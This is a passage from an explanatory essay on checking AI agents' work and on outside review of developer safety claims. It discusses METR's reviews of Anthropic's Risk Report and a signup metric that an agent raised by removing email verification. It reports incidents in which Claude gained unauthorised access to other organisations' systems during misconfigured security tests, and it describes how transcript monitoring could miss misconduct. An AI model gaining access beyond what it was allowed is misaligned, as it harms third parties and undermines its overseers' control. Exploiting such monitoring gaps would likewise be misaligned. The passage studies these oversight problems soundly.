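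A signup counter can also misjudge changes. When the agent removed email verification, signups rose and the third evaluator counted the change as an improvement. The stronger model's objection was that this would only add unverified signups, which is a reasonable concern for a real business. The counter would also reward a page that misled people into signing up. It gives no credit for useful maintenance that leaves signups unchanged, or for a temporary loss that makes a later improvement possible.

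Real measurements are also noisy, unlike the simulator's. Suppose a company shows each version of its site to 1,000 visitors and accepts the new one if it gets more signups. If a change raises the true signup rate from 10% to 11%, the company will still reject it about 23% of the time because of random variation. If a change lowers the rate from 10% to 9%, the company will accept it about 22% of the time. Measuring real outcomes means the decision doesn't depend on the agent's account, but the company still needs enough data and a measure of what it actually wants.

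### Review by another organisation

A developer can also ask another organisation to assess its evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an assessment of *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment affecting their behaviour generally is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The support for the second claim includes experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training processes and tests of the current models. Claude, one of the models assessed, also reviewed the assessment, and the report includes that review.

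METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

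The reviewers were independent of Anthropic, but nearly all of their evidence came from the company. They worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. That version included examples missing from the public one, which led them to conclude that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. But they could not search the underlying records for examples that Anthropic had overlooked, so they had little chance of finding a problem that the company's tests had missed.

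Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during publication. The veto evidently did not prevent criticism in this case. In general, though, such a veto makes favourable reviews weaker evidence, because readers can't know whether the company blocked unfavourable ones.

Preparing evidence for outsiders can uncover mistakes. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The tests were supposed to run without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic discovered a set that the scan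 had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. It was far broader than the earlier search, but it was still selective checking, because Claude never reviewed the transcripts that the first stage did not flag. The reviewer also came from the same family as the models under review, so it might not recognise some kinds of misconduct. A random sample of unflagged transcripts, read by people or by another developer's model, would test both weaknesses.

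METR (2026) also disputed a separate claim in Anthropic's February report, that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. After seeing some non-public material, METR concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this claim.

METR reviewed the corresponding part of the August report with much more access, including to a private version and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

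Greater access helped the reviewers more than it helped the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where redactions had affected the evidence for them. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside readers cannot check which one it best supports.
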